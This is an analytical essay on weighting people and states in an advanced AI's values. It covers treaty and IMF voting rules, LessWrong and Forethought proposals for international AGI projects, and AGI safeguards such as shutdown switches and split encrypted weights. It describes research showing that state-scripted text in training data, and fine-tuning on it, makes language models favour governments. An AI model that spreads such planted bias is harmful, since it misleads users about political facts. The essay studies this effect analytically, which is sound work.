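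In August 2025 OpenAI published the results of a study in which more than 1,000 people around the world judged its models' behaviour. It compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should act, and chose to adopt some of the changes they suggested but not others.

Kirk et al. and Huang et al. explain in detail whom they asked, but neither group proposes a rule for how much a Nigerian's answer should count relative to an American's in a model that serves both. PRISM's equal regional quotas come closest, but they determine who takes part, not how a developer must use the ratings.

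### Governments in the training text

Before developers collect anyone's ratings, they train a language model to predict large amounts of text, much of it from the web. At this stage, someone's influence on the model depends on how much text they publish and whether developers can copy it. A government that runs many free news sites can therefore influence the model without developers deciding to include its views, while its critics may publish nothing or publish behind a paywall.

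Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, traced this process for China. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of training text, for long passages matching about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and about 199,000 from an official study app. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, which was 1.64% of the total but about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of the copied text.

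To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues gave further training to Llama 2, an open-weight model. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web text had a similar but weaker effect. Training on 64,000 scripted articles changed the model's description of China from an autocracy to a democracy, which is how the State Council describes it.

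Companies don't reveal exactly what they train their models on, so Waight and colleagues also compared commercial models' answers in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants read pairs of GPT-3.5 answers about China without knowing which one answered the question asked in Chinese. They judged that answer more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time, compared with about half the time for questions on other subjects.

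Finally, the paper examined 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of a particular language. In countries with less press freedom, models tended to be more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. This result is a correlation, and people who write in a country's language may think better of its government for reasons unrelated to censorship. The training experiment makes the paper's explanation more plausible, but it used a small model and could not reproduce a commercial company's methods.

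Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, extended the search to 118 million state media articles in 114 languages. State media made up 0.2% to 0.6% of English web pages in each collection they examined, but 17.8% of Uyghur pages and 7.8% of Belarusian ones. These figures count independent public broadcasters and American government outlets as state media, so the Uyghur figure includes more than Chinese state media.

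Within English-language state media, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 classification of outlets, which now counts the American government's broadcasters as controlled, to every year. With the 2022 classification, the share still rises from 33% to 82%. Much of the recent increase came because independent broadcasters blocked the programs that copy web pages, while controlled outlets mostly did not.

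The amount of state media in the data is neither proportional to population nor equal across states. Li and colleagues found 852,000 non-English pages from Belarus, which has about nine million people, and 419,000 from China. Belarus had more than 300 times as many pages per person as China. India, whose state media consists mainly of radio and television, was underrepresented or absent.

State media can also affect a model after training, if the model looks things up before answering. Li and colleagues asked four models about 251 disputed territories and found that giving them a country's state media shifted their answers towards that country's claims. The models were already old when the study appeared, so newer ones may be less affected. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) finds that AI systems tend to favour state-controlled outlets as sources when asked questions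 in the country's own language.

Removing all state media from a model's training data would make developers less likely to mistake a government's statements for its citizens' opinions. But it would also remove nearly a fifth of the Uyghur text in Li and colleagues' collection, and it would add nothing from Uyghurs who are afraid to write.

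## What powerful states have accepted in treaties and constitutions

Survey researchers and AI developers can weight countries however they like without any government's agreement, but a state can refuse to join a new organisation or federation if it dislikes the rules. The rules that powerful states have accepted are therefore some evidence of which unit they might accept for an AI, though what they asked for in return is often more informative.

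### Philadelphia, 1787

The thirteen American states at first shared a weak common government in which each state had one vote. In 1787 delegates from twelve of them met in Philadelphia to design a stronger one. Virginia, the most populous state, proposed two chambers with seats in proportion to each state's tax contributions or free population. New Jersey proposed keeping one vote per state. James Wilson of Pennsylvania asked whether the new government was "for men, or for the imaginary beings called States". Gunning Bedford of Delaware replied for the small states that if the large ones broke up the union, the small ones would find a foreign ally.

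The delegates settled on a House of Representatives with seats allotted by population and a Senate with two seats for each state. The three-fifths clause increased the South's share of House seats. Both chambers had to pass every law. The large states also got a rule that only the House could introduce tax bills, and the small states got a guarantee that no amendment could take away a state's equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent.

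Virginia and Pennsylvania voted against this compromise, but it passed by five states to four, with Massachusetts divided, because the convention gave each state one vote. In the 1790 census, the four states that opposed it had about 1.5 million people and the five that supported it had about 1.2 million. If votes had been weighted by population, the small states would probably have done worse. The large states stayed anyway because the alternative was a failing union and possibly no union.

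Virginia then had about 13 times as many people as Delaware. California now has nearly 70 times as many as Wyoming, and the two states still have the same number of senators.

### Equal votes and five vetoes

The founders of the United Nations also used two bodies, but gave them very different powers. Every member has one vote in the General Assembly, whose resolutions are mostly not binding. The Security Council can impose sanctions or authorise war, and its decisions bind every member (van der Merwe and Hadshar, *Research note on the UN Charter*). A substantive decision there now needs nine of the fifteen votes, and China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States can each block it by voting against it.

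*The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* (James, 2023) finds that the leaders of all four sponsoring powers (the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China) wanted a veto, though people often blame Stalin for it. They disagreed about whether a country could use its veto in a dispute to which it was a party. Stalin insisted that it could, because the Soviet Union would have few allies on the Security Council. Roosevelt also worried that the Council might take up a dispute between the United States and Mexico in which the Americans had no vote. Truman later wrote that the US Senate, which had kept the country out of the League of Nations, would not have approved any arrangement without a veto.

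The smaller countries opposed the great powers' veto at San Francisco in 1945. Herbert Evatt of Australia said they could accept a veto in "a shooting-match", because the great powers would have to do the shooting, but not "on a talking match". They won the point about talking in June, when Stalin gave up the Soviet claim to a veto over what the Council could discuss, but they could not change the veto itself. Senator Tom Connally told the delegates they could go home and say they had defeated the veto, but they would also have to say they had torn up the charter, and he ripped up his copy in front of them. The committee approved the veto by 30 votes to 2, with 15 abstentions.

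Simpson (2004), in *The Great Powers, sovereign equality and the making of the United Nations*, calls this kind of arrangement "legalised hegemony". Military power mattered most in deciding who got a veto, but some vetoes went to countries that could not have wrecked the organisation by staying away. James thinks only the American, British and Soviet vetoes were indispensable. Britain pushed for France to have one, the United States pushed for China, and Roosevelt considered Brazil for a while.

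Leaders mentioned population only in their speeches. In December 1943 Roosevelt told radio listeners that the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union, China and their allies represented more than three-quarters of humanity. He could reach that figure only by counting colonial subjects, including nearly 400 million people in British India. Britain and France each have a veto on the UN Security Council, but India does not, although it now has more than ten times their combined population.

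The Assembly binds its members on one important matter, the UN budget, which they have to pay. In 1985 the United States paid a quarter of that budget but had only one vote. Congress passed the Kassebaum Amendment, which threatened to withhold part of the American contribution unless votes on the budget were weighted by contribution. The Assembly never adopted weighted votes, but in 1986 it agreed to seek consensus on the budget, which gave large contributors something close to a veto. *Reconciling power and equality* (2000), which discusses the amendment, points out that large states denied enough votes may participate less or work behind the scenes to undo a group's decisions.

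### Votes that follow money

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries in financial trouble. Each member has a quota, which determines how much it contributes, how much it can borrow and most of its votes. The formula that guides quotas has four terms, which Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) defines. With its usual weights, and with each term measured as a share of the world total, it is

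(0.5 × GDP + 0.3 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

Openness is the sum of a country's payments to and receipts from abroad, variability is how much its receipts and capital flows fluctuate, and reserves are its holdings of gold and foreign currency. The exponent slightly reduces the differences between countries. The formula does not include population. Under a reform described by the IMF (2010), only 5.502% of all votes are divided equally among member states, which gives each of the 191 members about 0.03%.

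The table uses vote shares for September 2026 from HK01's *世行行長美國定、IMF總裁歐洲定 布雷頓森林體系裡中國拿到什麼* (2026), except for India's, which is approximate.

| Country | Share of IMF votes | Share of world population | Votes per head (equal share = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.49% | 4.2% | 3.9 |
| Japan | 6.14% | about 1.5% | about 4 |
| China | 6.08% | 17.0% | 0.36 |
| Germany | 5.31% | about 1.0% | about 5 |
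| India | about 2.6% | 17.8% | 0.15 |

Major IMF decisions need 85% of the votes, so the United States can block them alone, as GZERO Media's *The IMF has survived Trump's hostility toward global institutions* explains. No other member can, although Japan, China and Germany could together. But *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) notes that American voting power, measured by how often the country's votes decide the result, falls steeply as the required majority rises. The United States has given up some of its ability to push decisions through in return for a guaranteed veto.

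Governments chose the IMF's voting rules with particular results in mind. Raymond Mikesell, the economist who wrote the first quota formula in 1943, later recalled that Harry Dexter White of the US Treasury had told him roughly what quotas the formula should give the four main allies. When the American share of the votes fell to about 20% in the 1970s, members raised the threshold for amending the rules from 80% to 85%. The reform of 2010 reduced the American share from 16.727% to 16.479%, which is still above 15% and so enough to block an amendment.

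China complains that its IMF votes lag behind its economy. HK01 puts China at about 16.9% of world GDP in 2025, with an economy 4.6 times the size of Japan's but slightly fewer votes. The Business Times' *China's funding of development institutions up sharply* reports that American and other Western officials have slowed changes that would give China more votes, saying that there is no consensus on a new division and that China lacks transparency. In 2023 members agreed to raise every quota by half, which would leave the shares unchanged, but the increase has not taken effect. Fitzgerald (2026) reported in April, in *US Treasury's Bessent repeats calls for IMF and World Bank to drop*, that it still needed the approval of the US Congress, and in October the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was still trying to get it. Bessent also said that any future realignment should reflect members' positions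 in the world economy, according to IANS's *US urges stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies'*.

The World Bank has a similar structure. The United States had 16.05% of the votes in its main lending arm in April 2026, according to the World Bank's *United States* (2026). GZERO Media reports that Donald Trump's administration withdrew from 66 international bodies early in his second term but stayed in the IMF and pressed it to change. This is only limited evidence, because the IMF is useful to the United States for many reasons, but a powerful state can clearly accept a body more easily when it can block what it dislikes.

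### Satellites and fusion

Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites, is an unusual case because the United States could have built the network alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how it came to share control. (Whether AI should follow this example is a question for the next section.)

Under the interim agreements of 1964, each member's share of the votes depended on its use of the system, which members first estimated from international telephone traffic. This gave the United States about 60% of the votes. The estimate also included domestic calls over long distances, such as those to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico, which raised the American share. New members together could never hold more than 17% of the votes, so the American share could not fall below 50.5%.

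Under a simple majority rule, the United States could have outvoted all the other members combined. For fourteen kinds of important decision, it therefore needed another 12.5% of the votes, which meant winning over at least some Europeans. On budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% if the members had not reached agreement after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them forever.

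The other governments accepted this because they got access to the technology and a promise to renegotiate within a few years. European governments had thought about threatening to build a rival system but realised they couldn't. The United States wanted a quick propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and needed ground stations in other countries. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, limited the American share to 40% however much the country used the system, and an American company gradually lost its role as manager. So a dominant state did give up its majority, as it had expected to, but it gave it up to other heavy users of telephones, and a country with many people and few telephones gained little.

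ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in France, has fewer members, including several great powers. The European Union pays about 45% of the construction cost and has about the same share of the votes. China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States each have roughly a tenth of the cost and the votes. India therefore has the same vote as South Korea, although South Korea has only about 52 million people. Many of the most important decisions, including those on the budget, new members and how to divide costs, need unanimity. The hardest bargaining was over the site. Japan withdrew its bid to host the reactor in 2005 in return for extra contracts, extra staff posts and European support for a Japanese director-general.

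### The seabed and the missing American

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea calls the ocean floor beyond national borders "the common heritage of mankind", but the International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining there, gives each member state one vote in its Assembly rather than weighting people equally. A Council of 36 members makes the more specific decisions, and a 1994 agreement divides it into four chambers: large consumers of the minerals, large investors in seabed mining, large exporters from mines on land, and developing countries.

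If the Council cannot reach consensus, a substantive decision needs a two-thirds majority and fails if a majority in any chamber opposes it. The first three chambers have four members each, so three large investors can block a decision that the other 33 countries support. Dividing the financial benefits requires consensus. The agreement also reserved a seat among the consumers for the largest economy at the time, which everyone understood to be the United States.

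The United States has never taken the seat. Ronald Reagan refused to sign the original convention in 1982. Bill Clinton signed the 1994 agreement, which met most of the American objections, but the Senate has never voted on it. Forethought attributes the American absence to the lack of weighted voting. That is probably part of the reason, but opponents also objected to paying royalties to an international body and submitting to its jurisdiction, which weighted voting would not have changed. In April 2025, Donald Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining the international seabed under American law.

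China, Russia, Britain and France all joined, so most of the great powers were willing to accept the chambers. The Authority also shows that such a compromise is weaker when one state thinks it can take what it wants without joining.

### Where population does count

The European Union comes closest to a binding system that weights countries by population. Under the Treaty of Lisbon, most laws pass the Council, where governments vote, if at least 55% of member states (currently 15 of 27) support them and those states contain at least 65% of the EU's people. A law that misses only the population threshold still passes unless at least four states oppose it, so the three largest can't block a law by themselves. Laws usually also need a majority in the directly elected European Parliament, where large countries have more seats but small ones have more seats per person.

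The members took half a century to get this far. Earlier treaties tied each government's votes only loosely to its population. The Treaty of Nice of 2001 gave Germany 29 votes and Poland 27, though Germany had more than twice as many people. Germany stood to gain most from counting people, which would roughly double its share of the votes and hardly change Poland's.

Poland objected to the change in its position relative to Germany. At a summit in June 2007 it demanded weights based on the square root of population, known as Penrose's rule. The rule had a respectable theory behind it and would have given Germany about 1.5 times Poland's weight instead of 2.2 times. Poland's prime minister, Jarosław Kaczyński, also argued that without the Second World War Poland would have had 66 million people instead of 38 million. The other governments refused to change the formula but agreed to delay it,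 keeping the Nice rules until 2014 with an option to use them until 2017.

Even in the EU, governments have kept their vetoes over tax and most foreign and security policy. The EU weights votes by population only on some subjects, though its members already share a market, a court and, in most cases, a currency.

If the whole world used the EU's thresholds, a decision would need the support of 107 of the 193 UN members, representing 65% of the world's people. India and China together have 34.8%, just short of what they would need to block a decision. The United States, which can now block decisions alone in the Security Council and the IMF, would need partners with almost 31% of the world's people.

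### Two proposals that failed

In *World Peace through World Law* (1958), the American lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn proposed rewriting the UN Charter to abolish the veto and give the General Assembly binding powers over disarmament, backed by a world police force. Seats would be allotted by population band, with 30 representatives for each of the four largest countries (China, India, the Soviet Union and the United States) and one for each of the smallest. Clark and Sohn rejected equal votes for states because no large country would let tiny ones make laws for it, and they also rejected strict proportionality. Representatives would vote as individuals, and voters would eventually elect them directly.

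The cap at 30 seats was a concession to the Americans and Soviets. Around 1960 China had well over three times as many people as the United States, so under the cap an American would have had more than three times the weight of a Chinese person. Even so, no major power took up the plan, and it is hard to see why one with a veto would have. Both superpowers would have had to disarm and then obey an assembly in which they held a small minority of the seats.

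Equal emission rights had more powerful supporters. In 1991 the Indian environmentalists Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain argued that everyone has an equal claim on the atmosphere's capacity to absorb greenhouse gases. Aubrey Meyer, a campaigner in London, turned a similar idea into a plan called *contraction and convergence*, in which total emissions would fall while each country's allowance moved towards the same amount per person. African governments, India and China supported equal per-person rights during the 1997 Kyoto negotiations. India's prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, said in 2002 that the ethos of democracy could support no other norm.

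The governments that supported equal emission allowances per person also stood to gain from them. In 1997 an average American emitted about 20 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and an average Indian about one, so equal allowances would have let India sell rights that the United States would have had to buy. The American delegation said that the idea might suit some later agreement. The Kyoto Protocol instead required rich countries to cut emissions by a percentage of their 1990 levels, so the countries that had polluted most started with the largest allowances. Even with this advantage, the United States did not ratify the protocol.

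A few leaders argued against their own country's immediate interest. Angela Merkel suggested in 2007 that emissions per person should converge in the long run, although Germans emitted far more per person than the world average. But China now emits more per person than the EU, so its officials have had good reason to prefer formulas that count past emissions. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each government chooses its own target, and the negotiators did not divide emission rights among countries.

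This proposal was closer to weighting nations by population than to giving each person equal weight. Governments would have received the allowances without any obligation to share the proceeds with the people whose numbers justified those allowances. The majorities who told Fabre and colleagues that they favoured equal rights per person had a better claim to speak for persons than most of the negotiators did.

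### Voting rules in 266 organisations

A handful of famous treaties may not be representative. *Balancing design objectives* (Blake and Payton, 2015) covers a much larger sample of 266 organisations that governments founded between 1944 and 2005. According to Forethought, about 45% of them use equal votes and majority rule, 35% require unanimity and 20% use weighted votes.

An organisation's voting rule depends heavily on its type. Holding other characteristics fixed, Blake and Payton estimate that being a bank or fund raises the probability of weighted voting by 76 percentage points, and regulating a commodity such as coffee or tin raises it by 30. A bank needs members with money, and a commodity agreement needs the main producers and consumers. Having a major power among the founders raises the probability by only eight points. Security organisations are 48 points more likely to require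 unanimity. Unanimity becomes impractical in large organisations. With more than 40 founders, the estimated probability of majority rule is above 90%, at least for bodies without a major power or a financial or commodity role. Whether the founders were democracies made no significant difference.

The study records only one voting rule for the main body of each organisation, so it doesn't capture a system like the UN's, with equal votes in one body and vetoes in another. It also counts every kind of unequal vote as "weighted", so the data don't show how often governments weighted votes by population.

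Posner and Sykes (2014) offer an explanation of such choices in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*. A low voting threshold saves time but lets some states exploit others. Forethought's summary of their argument calls the burden of slow decisions *decision costs* and the harm from exploitation *exploitation costs*. It adds two other factors: how differently a decision affects different states, and how much each state cares about the future. Unanimity protects every member but lets any one of them block a decision. Giving more votes to a state with much more to lose protects it with less delay, which helps explain why lenders have more votes than borrowers.

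The same reasoning could favour population, because a decision that affects every person affects more people in India than in Iceland. Governments have seldom applied it that way. A government with a large population has less to withhold than a large contributor, which can take its money elsewhere. Posner and Sykes blame the defects of existing rules more on how hard such rules are to design than on great powers. They suggest *quadratic voting*, in which a voter can buy extra votes on an issue at a cost that rises with the square of the number bought, so ten votes cost a hundred times as much as one. This would let states show how much they care, like the budgets of influence in Bostrom's parliamentary model, but the parties would still have to decide the size of each state's budget.

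### Does the pattern hold?

As a rough generalisation from most of these cases, powerful states accept equal votes on decisions that do not bind them, but want votes weighted by money or capability on decisions that do. They accept votes weighted by population only when they are already closely integrated with the other members.

The American Senate is an obvious exception, since its states have equal votes and its decisions bind. Virginia could tolerate it because nothing could become law without the House. The European Central Bank is a stronger exception. Until 2015 the head of Germany's central bank had one vote on interest rates, the same as the head of Malta's. Germany agreed to this only after the treaty had fixed the bank's main goal, stable prices, and made its governors independent of their governments. This suggests that a powerful state might accept equal votes on how to run an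 AI system whose goals it had already approved, but still refuse to let equal votes decide those goals.

The World Trade Organization gives each member one vote and has issued binding rulings against the largest economies. In practice its members decide by consensus, so the United States can block decisions it dislikes. Its refusal to approve new judges left the appeals body unable to function in 2019. NATO members also decide by consensus, including on war. In both cases powerful states accepted formal equality because it came with a veto, even though weaker states got one too.

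Population-weighted voting also exists outside close unions. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, a worldwide association of national parliaments, gives each member between 10 and 23 votes, depending on its country's population. But its resolutions are not binding, and the US Congress is not a member.

Powerful states seem to care less about whether the unit is persons or states than about whether they have a veto. A state with a veto can do no worse under an organisation's decisions than it would have done without them, just as the disagreement point sets a minimum for each party in the bargaining models. With that protection, it may not mind much how the remaining votes are divided. I would not expect it to accept population weights without a veto merely because they were fair.

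### Decisions that governments can change

All these agreements give governments some way to change the terms later. The IMF reviews its quotas regularly, and Intelsat's members renegotiated their shares within a decade. In 1945 Truman told the delegates at San Francisco that the Charter was not a final or perfect instrument and would improve with time. A value target might be permanent, and a bad bargain would then do much more harm.

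The Charter's history is a reason to be cautious about promises of later revision. The Security Council has grown from eleven members to fifteen, but the five permanent members still have their vetoes because they can block any amendment. The states' equal vote in the American Senate is almost as secure. Even in institutions that can change, the choice of unit has often changed the least.

Weak states also accept unequal votes partly because they can leave. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, in *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, found exit clauses in 41% of founding treaties that require unanimity, 57% of those with equal votes and majority rule, and 77% of those with weighted votes. During the 1944 negotiations to found the IMF, an adviser to the US State Department argued that the right to withdraw would restrain countries with large shares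 of the vote, since small countries could leave if the others ignored their interests. A country that left an organisation running a powerful AI could hardly escape the changes the AI was making to the world.

Most international bodies also depend on their members to carry out decisions. Governments that lose a vote can delay carrying out the decision, and large members know this. An AI that could act by itself would remove much of that protection. Weak states would then have more reason to demand equal weight or a veto of their own, and strong states would have less need to agree.

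A veto over an AI's values might also fail to protect states the way a Security Council veto does. When a permanent member blocks a resolution, the world mostly stays as it was. If a government blocks an agreement on an AI's values, the leading developer may go ahead without one. The veto would then mostly benefit the state winning the AI race and do very little for those behind it.

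## Current proposals for sharing control of advanced AI, and what governments say

Powerful states have usually demanded a large share or a veto before joining anything that binds them. Writers on advanced AI disagree about whether these states will do so again. Some expect a deal among whoever holds power at the time. Others think a race would be so dangerous that equal weight for every person could be the easiest rule to agree on.

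### Would anyone agree to count everyone?

In 2025, members of LessWrong, an online forum where Yudkowsky's ideas have many readers, discussed a proposal to align AI with all sentient beings, not just humans. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum, replied that the proposal confused caring about someone with needing their cooperation. He argued that humans belong in the extrapolation base because they control what future AI systems will care about and have to coordinate with one another to build them. Arbital gives much the same reason for leaving out animals.

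Habryka said he would back "each alive human one vote", mainly because it was the most obvious rule for people to agree on, and he would switch if somebody found a more obvious one. He did not want to haggle over the details because any reasonable division of influence seemed to him far better than a fight for world domination. Each extra detail also gives people something else to fight about, and they may decide to race for the AI instead.

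He also argued that simple instructions are easier to inspect, which matters because anyone verifying an agreement will have to inspect the instructions that the builders give the AI. This supports a short rule more than counting persons, since "every state counts equally" is just as short. Counting persons does avoid disputes over which states belong on the list. But an inspector who found the right sentence in the instructions would still not know whether the AI had modelled 8.3 billion people correctly.

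Another participant thought equal weight too unlikely to be much worth discussing as a practical option. He expected a few powerful people, some of them representing nations, to negotiate an ad hoc division, and he guessed that neither he nor Habryka would hear about the talks until they were over. He said that if CEV were really a bargain, heads of state and employees of AI companies would get far more than their share. He knew of no bargaining problem that the parties had solved by weighing everyone in the world equally.

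Habryka answered that many countries already govern themselves by something close to one person, one vote, so extending it to the world would be a fairly small step. Others on the forum doubted this. One pointed out that no country holds a referendum on whether to launch nuclear weapons, although choosing an AI's values need not be as rushed as a launch decision, which may take minutes. Another suggested that governments gave ordinary people power largely because economies needed their work and ideas, a reason that would disappear if AI did that work. Most people's disagreement point (what they would get if no deal were reached) would fall as their labour lost its value, so they would do better to settle the rule before AI replaced them.

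Past treaties support Habryka's opponent on what powerful states will offer. They are also evidence against Habryka's further claim that a very unequal deal would probably collapse into a race. Small states objected to the veto at San Francisco but signed the UN Charter anyway, and most countries have joined the IMF. But those countries could still run their own affairs afterwards, and few could have built a rival organisation. A government with its own advanced AI project would have an alternative to signing.

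The two positions are also easier to combine than they seemed in the argument. A few governments could negotiate who holds a veto over the AI's values, and those values could still start by counting everyone equally. Arbital's second vote for the project's contributors has this structure.

### A project that might become a government

Forethought, a research group whose notes on voting rules came up earlier, has tried to design an arrangement that the United States might accept. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) collects this work, most of which Forethought does not plan to continue. Forethought defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can.

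*AGI and World Government* explains why votes in such a project could matter so much. Somebody has to decide which values the AI follows, what it does when its written principles are unclear, and when to change those principles. The project's governing board is the obvious candidate. If AGI then led quickly to superintelligence, the board would control something that could disarm every army and run almost the whole economy. Board members would then share in governing the world, and their votes on the AI's principles would be votes on its value target. Forethought does not claim that this scenario will happen, only that nobody can rule it out.

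Forethought would give that power to a coalition of democracies whose members have fixed, unequal votes. It rejects both one-person-one-vote and one-country-one-vote, and says it holds its conclusions weakly. Some of its reasons are better than others.

**Feasibility.** A global democracy would require the United States to give up a great deal of power. Pushing for one might also reduce the chance of any shared project, and a purely American project could end in something like autocracy. The record of treaties supports the first claim, and the second is a reasonable guess about American politics. Both claims concern who sits on the board. An American government that insisted on most of the votes might still agree that the AI should count everybody's wishes equally, especially if the government could inspect the result before approving it.

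Forethought points out that going from one ruler to 100 million represented people multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion multiplies it by only about ten. Most of the gain in moral diversity therefore comes from avoiding a dictator.

The arithmetic is right, but the argument assumes that people inside the coalition resemble those outside. If diversity were the only aim, a small random sample of the world's population would be better than a large coalition of allies. In a random sample of 1,000 people, the chance of missing a view that 1% of humanity holds is about 1 in 23,000. A coalition of 800 million people from nine rich countries could miss that view if nobody in those countries holds it. The argument also leaves out fairness, since Nigerians may want to be asked even if Canadians hold most of the same opinions.

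Forethought adds that either arrangement would leave out most beings who matter morally, because most are animals, digital minds or people not yet born. That is true, but it is a poor reason to leave out another seven billion living people who could be consulted.

**Authoritarian attitudes.** The survey comparison behind this worry depends largely on India, as the Pew figures showed.

Forethought worries that a country could take over by growing its population faster than others, either with digital minds or with artificial wombs and robots to raise the children. As with copied minds, this is a reason to count populations as of a fixed date, but not to give anyone more votes than that count would. Forethought acknowledges that fixed weights could become very disproportionate and does not resolve this problem.

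**Small states.** Forethought says that if every country had an equal vote, about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. To have that much, a country must have fewer than 3.5 million people. Only about sixty United Nations members are that small, so the figure of 100 is right only if the list includes territories such as Guam. Forethought objects that such power is arbitrary and very undemocratic. The objection still holds with the lower figure, but Forethought's own plan also has trouble avoiding it.

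### Intelsat for AGI in numbers

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a single project modelled on the satellite organisation Intelsat. Members would invest in the project, which would hire one or more companies to build AGI. They would also agree not to train the most advanced models outside it. Each member's voting power would be based on the share of the project it owns.

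| Holder | Share of equity | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | 4.2% |
| Eight other founders | 15% | about 5% |
| Buyers who join later, including companies | 23% | – |
| All countries in good standing | 10% | – |

The other founders are the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first four already share intelligence with the United States, and the rest supply equipment or materials that chipmakers need. Forethought openly selects founders for what they could withhold, so its proposal is close to a power-weighted bargain. Forethought admits the group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as possibly the only feasible way to get any real international control.

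Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, so it would have a strong claim to be a founder on the same grounds. Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join, though Taiwan could buy a share later.

The United States could decide ordinary questions alone, since these need only a simple majority. Major decisions, including when to deploy or release a model and what basic principles the AI follows, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founders. The AI's values are therefore among the few matters on which the United States would need its partners' support.

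How much it would need them depends on which shares carry votes. Companies can own equity but cannot vote with it, and Forethought would sell the 23% in stages. It is unclear whether the equity reserved for countries in good standing would carry votes.

| Equity that carries votes | United States' share of votes | All nine founders' share |
|---|---|---|
| All 100% | 52% | 67% |
| All except the 23% for sale, because it is unsold or companies own it | 67.5% | 87% |
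| Only the founders' equity | 77.6% | 100% |

In the second and third cases, the United States would have two-thirds of the votes. Only the requirement for six founders would stop it from choosing the AI's principles alone, and that requirement appears in Forethought's summary of the plan but not in its draft treaty. Under the draft, the United States, with 4.2% of the world's people, could write the value target alone on the day the project opened. If other governments then bought slightly more than 1% of the equity, the United States would fall below two-thirds, but one medium-sized ally's vote would restore the two-thirds majority.

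The margin in the first row is also narrow, since the founders hold 67% and need 66.7%. If the founders all agreed, the rest of the world could not block them even if it bought every share for sale, because it would hold at most 33%.

The six-founder rule strongly protects some small countries. Any four founders could block a change to the AI's principles by refusing to agree to it. New Zealand, the Netherlands, Australia and Canada, which together have about 1.1% of the world's people, could therefore block a change, while India and China, with 35%, could not.

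Forethought proposes other safeguards in addition to voting. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and leaders from every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If the technology allowed it, the project would also encrypt the AI's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and divide them among the founders so that nobody could use them without the consent of six founders. These measures matter more than the voting rule if the United States is tempted to take over the project once it succeeds, but they don't protect countries that are not founders.

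The plan would be temporary. Members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of building AGI, or by 2045 if that came first. Forethought hopes that people will design a better system after more thought and with AI's help. But the United States could block changes to the treaty, which count as major decisions, and the draft has no provision for a missed deadline. If the old rules continued, the countries with the most votes would have little reason to hurry.

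### The 10% for everyone else

Countries outside the project would be in good standing if they did not train very large models without permission or attack members. Together they would receive 10% of the equity, half of it divided equally among countries and half by population, which is the even mixture of states and persons considered earlier.

Suppose that all 193 United Nations members are in good standing, that founders also take their part of the reserve, and that the population half uses the 2026 figures. A country's percentage of the whole project is then

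5/193 + 5 × (its share of world population)

| Country | From the equal half | From the population half | Total | Equity per head (equal share of the whole project = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 0.026% | 0.889% | 0.915% | 0.05 |
| China | 0.026% | 0.851% | 0.877% | 0.05 |
| Tuvalu | 0.026% | 0.000006% | 0.026% | about 215 |

If the project were worth $10 trillion, India's share would be worth about $62 per Indian and Tuvalu's about $259,000 per Tuvaluan. The United States, with 52% plus its share of the reserve, would have about 12 times as much per person as an equal split among everyone in the world would give. The average American would own roughly 240 times as much of the project as the average Indian, a larger disparity than the hundredfold one that Forethought calls arbitrary in the case of small states.

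The results do not change much under other assumptions. If the founders took nothing from the reserve, India would get about 1.01% and China about 0.97%. If China lost its good standing, India would get about 1.1%. Neither country would qualify for the board through the reserve in any of these cases, because a seat requires more than 1% of the *investment* in the project and the reserve is a gift.

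India could buy more, but to match its share of the world's population it would need almost 17% of the equity, and only 23% is for sale. China would need about 16%, so the two countries could not both match their shares, even if no other country or company bought anything.

The reserve treats a ruler much as national weights scaled by population do. Good standing depends on what a government does about AI and how it behaves towards members, so a dictator who trained no large models and attacked nobody would qualify. His government would receive money for every citizen, including those it had imprisoned. Forethought proposes a promise not to use AI to persecute people, but no requirement that the money reach citizens. One improvement would be to pay the half allocated by population directly to individuals, as in the plan for equal payments from emission permits that Fabre and colleagues tested.

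### Shares for sale

Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) drops countries as the basic unit. Companies would develop AGI under the laws of the country where they operate, as they do now, and governments would encourage them to sell shares to investors worldwide. Each investor's stake would be proportional to her shares. Bostrom presents the model as a workable alternative to a secret national project or a new international body, since company law and stock markets already exist and people broadly understand them.

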